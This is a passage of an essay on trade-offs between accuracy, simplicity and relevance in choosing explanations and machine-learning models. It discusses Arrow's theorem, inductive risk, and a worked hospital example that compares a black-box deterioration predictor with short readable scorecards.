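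Michael Morreau denies that the theorem applies to theory choice, as Okasha explains in the same reply. He rejects the condition that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings. Voters could have had different preferences, but he thinks that if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule need not work for the reverse order. Accuracy rankings can vary, because different data could have favoured a different theory.

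Morreau's argument is plausible when simplicity is a property of the explanation itself, such as its number of parameters. It is less plausible when simplicity means ease of understanding. A railway engineer might find the signalling log easier to follow than a summary written for passengers, while a passenger would find the summary easier. Relevance also depends on who is asking. A rule for choosing explanations for many people therefore has to work for many different rankings, even if the explanations stay the same.

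Another response is to weaken the requirements for rational choice. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced view of what scientific rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. In the example of models X, Y and Z, there was a sensible reason to let X affect the choice between Y and Z, so the requirement that forbids this could be relaxed. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, describes the continuing debate as a dispute over whether theory choice can be modelled as social choice.

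### Whether numerical scores are enough

Watson and Floridi score accuracy, simplicity and relevance numerically, but that isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem, because the relevance score can't be compared directly with the other two. The accuracy and simplicity scores can both be shares of cases that someone gets wrong, so we can compare them with each other. The relevance score is an expected utility, which has no natural unit or zero, so Alice could multiply all her utilities by a thousand without changing any decision.

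Suppose a rule must compare two explanations without looking at any others, and its answer must not depend on the unit or zero point of the relevance scale. The rule can then use which explanation is more relevant, but not how much more. Such a rule can still meet all of Arrow's conditions. For example, it could add the two error rates, prefer the explanation with the lower total, and use relevance only to break ties. Neither error rate always decides the result, because a large drop in one can outweigh a small rise in the other.

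That rule gives the right answer in the bank example, where the explanations that cite wealth and race have the same error rates. But if the wealth explanation were more accurate by one case in a million, the rule would choose it, however much more useful the race explanation was. The scores avoid the theorem's result only by giving relevance almost no influence.

To give relevance more influence, Alice has to say how much utility she would give up to avoid an error. She might say that one extra wrong prediction per hundred is as bad as losing 0.2 units of utility. If she then doubled all her utilities, she would double the 0.2 as well, and the ranking would stay the same. Unless she specifies this trade-off, even "equal weights" has no definite meaning, because changing the unit of utility changes how much relevance counts.

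### Who should set the weights

Alice can choose the trade-off herself because the decision is hers. When an explanation or a model affects many people, it's less clear whose priorities should count. One influential view is that the choice has to be based on moral and social values. This view draws on the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one risks a mistake. How much evidence to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

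If leaving a disease untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, it's worth treating anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of having it, because at exactly 10 per cent the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). More data can improve the estimate of a patient's chance of having the disease, but can't show whether nine is the right ratio.

The philosopher Justin Biddle applies this argument to programs that predict reoffending. According to Grote and Buchholz, he holds that developers have to make value judgements throughout their work, including when they define the problem, choose the data and balance accuracy against interpretability. A less accurate program makes more mistakes about defendants, but mistakes are harder to notice and challenge when a program is less interpretable. These two problems may harm different people, so choosing between the programs means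 deciding whose interests come first.

Grote and Buchholz accept that machine learning isn't free of values, but they think a well-specified purpose often settles this trade-off. The purpose sometimes leads to a task for which a simple model is also among the most accurate, as with some tables of records, and sometimes makes one desideratum clearly more important than the other. On their definition, no trade-off is then left.

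Grote and Buchholz's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. They take its goal to be predicting increasingly complex structures as accurately as possible. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, and they are still far from understanding how proteins fold. So for now, Grote and Buchholz think developers should choose the model that predicts best, without appealing to moral values. Later, researchers might learn which parts of the model matter and train a simpler one to do nearly as well, although nobody had tried this with AlphaFold when Grote and Buchholz wrote.

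Grote and Buchholz also discuss combining a deep network with medical knowledge to analyze medical images. One such model, a prototype network that classifies breast lesions in mammograms, comes close to the best accuracy. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, since the network isn't simple but its reasoning resembles a doctor's.

The AlphaFold example shows that a purpose can settle the choice, but someone still has to choose the purpose. A biologist who wants to know why proteins fold as they do could reasonably prefer a less accurate model that reveals something about the mechanism. That biologist and one who prefers AlphaFold might agree on every fact about the two models. Their choice of purpose may well depend on value judgments, such as how urgently patients need new drugs.

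Courts are a harder case because people want different things from the same program. A judge may want the most accurate prediction, while a defendant wants a reason he can challenge. Specifying the purpose more precisely won't settle how to weigh the desiderata if they disagree about what the purpose is. Biddle's view is more convincing here, and Grote and Buchholz allow that knowledge and evidence alone may not resolve some cases. They limit their argument to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They leave out models trained on much of the internet because it's unclear how to measure the accuracy of a model that may have memorised the answers.

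### An order of work

Whoever sets the weights, it makes sense to set them late. Grote and Buchholz recommend spelling out the desiderata and the values behind them, listing the settings in which people might use the model, and then looking for modelling choices that ease the conflict in each. A similar order of work for explanations would be:

1. Fix the question and the user.
2. Search for an option that is best on everything.
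3. Measure what the best simple option still loses.
4. Change the vocabulary or the scope, and measure again.
5. Weigh only the options that remain.

The question and the user come first because we can't score relevance without a question, or ease of understanding without a user. The next three steps may remove or shrink the conflict before anyone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Someone who starts by weighting the desiderata may accept an avoidable loss.

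### A hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. In this invented example, out of every 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate and doctors have time for extra visits to 200. A night nurse has to use the patients' risk scores to decide whom the doctor should see first, so she needs to know why one patient has a higher score than another, rather than why a patient's score differs from the average.

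The 200 patients ranked highest by the hospital's existing 12-item checklist include 70 of the 100 who deteriorate. A black box with 60 inputs finds 84 in its top 200. A program that searches for accurate short scorecards produces one with five items, which finds 79. The scorecard is shorter than the checklist and finds nine more patients, but the black box finds five more than the scorecard.

The hospital checks this loss on 40,000 past records that neither model was trained on. Per 1,000 patients, the black box detects 9 deteriorating patients that the scorecard misses and misses 4 that the scorecard detects, a net difference of 5. The margin of error on that difference is about 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

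Staff then read the records of the patients the scorecard missed. Many had a breathing rate that was normal but rising, and the scorecard had no item for a change in breathing. They add the item "Breathing rate up by five or more since the last check." On a fresh set of records, the new scorecard finds 82 patients.

The remaining loss of 2 detections comes entirely from patients who had surgery in the past day. They make up 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 20 of them deteriorate. The black box finds 18 of those 20, while the scorecard finds 16. The hospital could therefore use the black box for these patients and the scorecard for everyone else.

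| Option | Deteriorating patients found, out of 100 | Patients whose score a nurse can work out, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-item checklist | 70 | 1,000 |
| Black box for everyone | 84 | 0 |
| Five-item scorecard | 79 | 1,000 |
| Six-item scorecard | 82 | 1,000 |
| Six-item scorecard, with the black box after surgery | 84 | 900 |

Using both models dominates using the black box for everyone. If we ignore the few seconds that the sixth item takes, only the last two options in the table remain. Two options can't form a cycle, and there is no compromise between them that weighting could exclude.

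The hospital also tests whether readable scores help nurses notice deliberate typing errors in records. They notice 40 per cent of the errors with the scorecard and 10 per cent with the black box. Suppose such errors hide one deteriorating surgical patient per 1,000 patients. With the scorecard, nurses would catch 0.3 more of these patients per 1,000, which reduces its loss from 2 to 1.7. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would miss 34 more deteriorating patients if it used the scorecard for everyone, and its nurses would be able to work out 2,000 more scores.

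The hospital should therefore use the scorecard for everyone only if it thinks that 59 readable scores are worth one more missed patient. If the score is only for sending doctors to the right beds, the hospital should use both models. If patients who have just had surgery are also entitled to know why the doctor saw someone else first, the hospital has to decide how much that explanation is worth. Those patients should have a say, because they would get the explanations and bear the risk.
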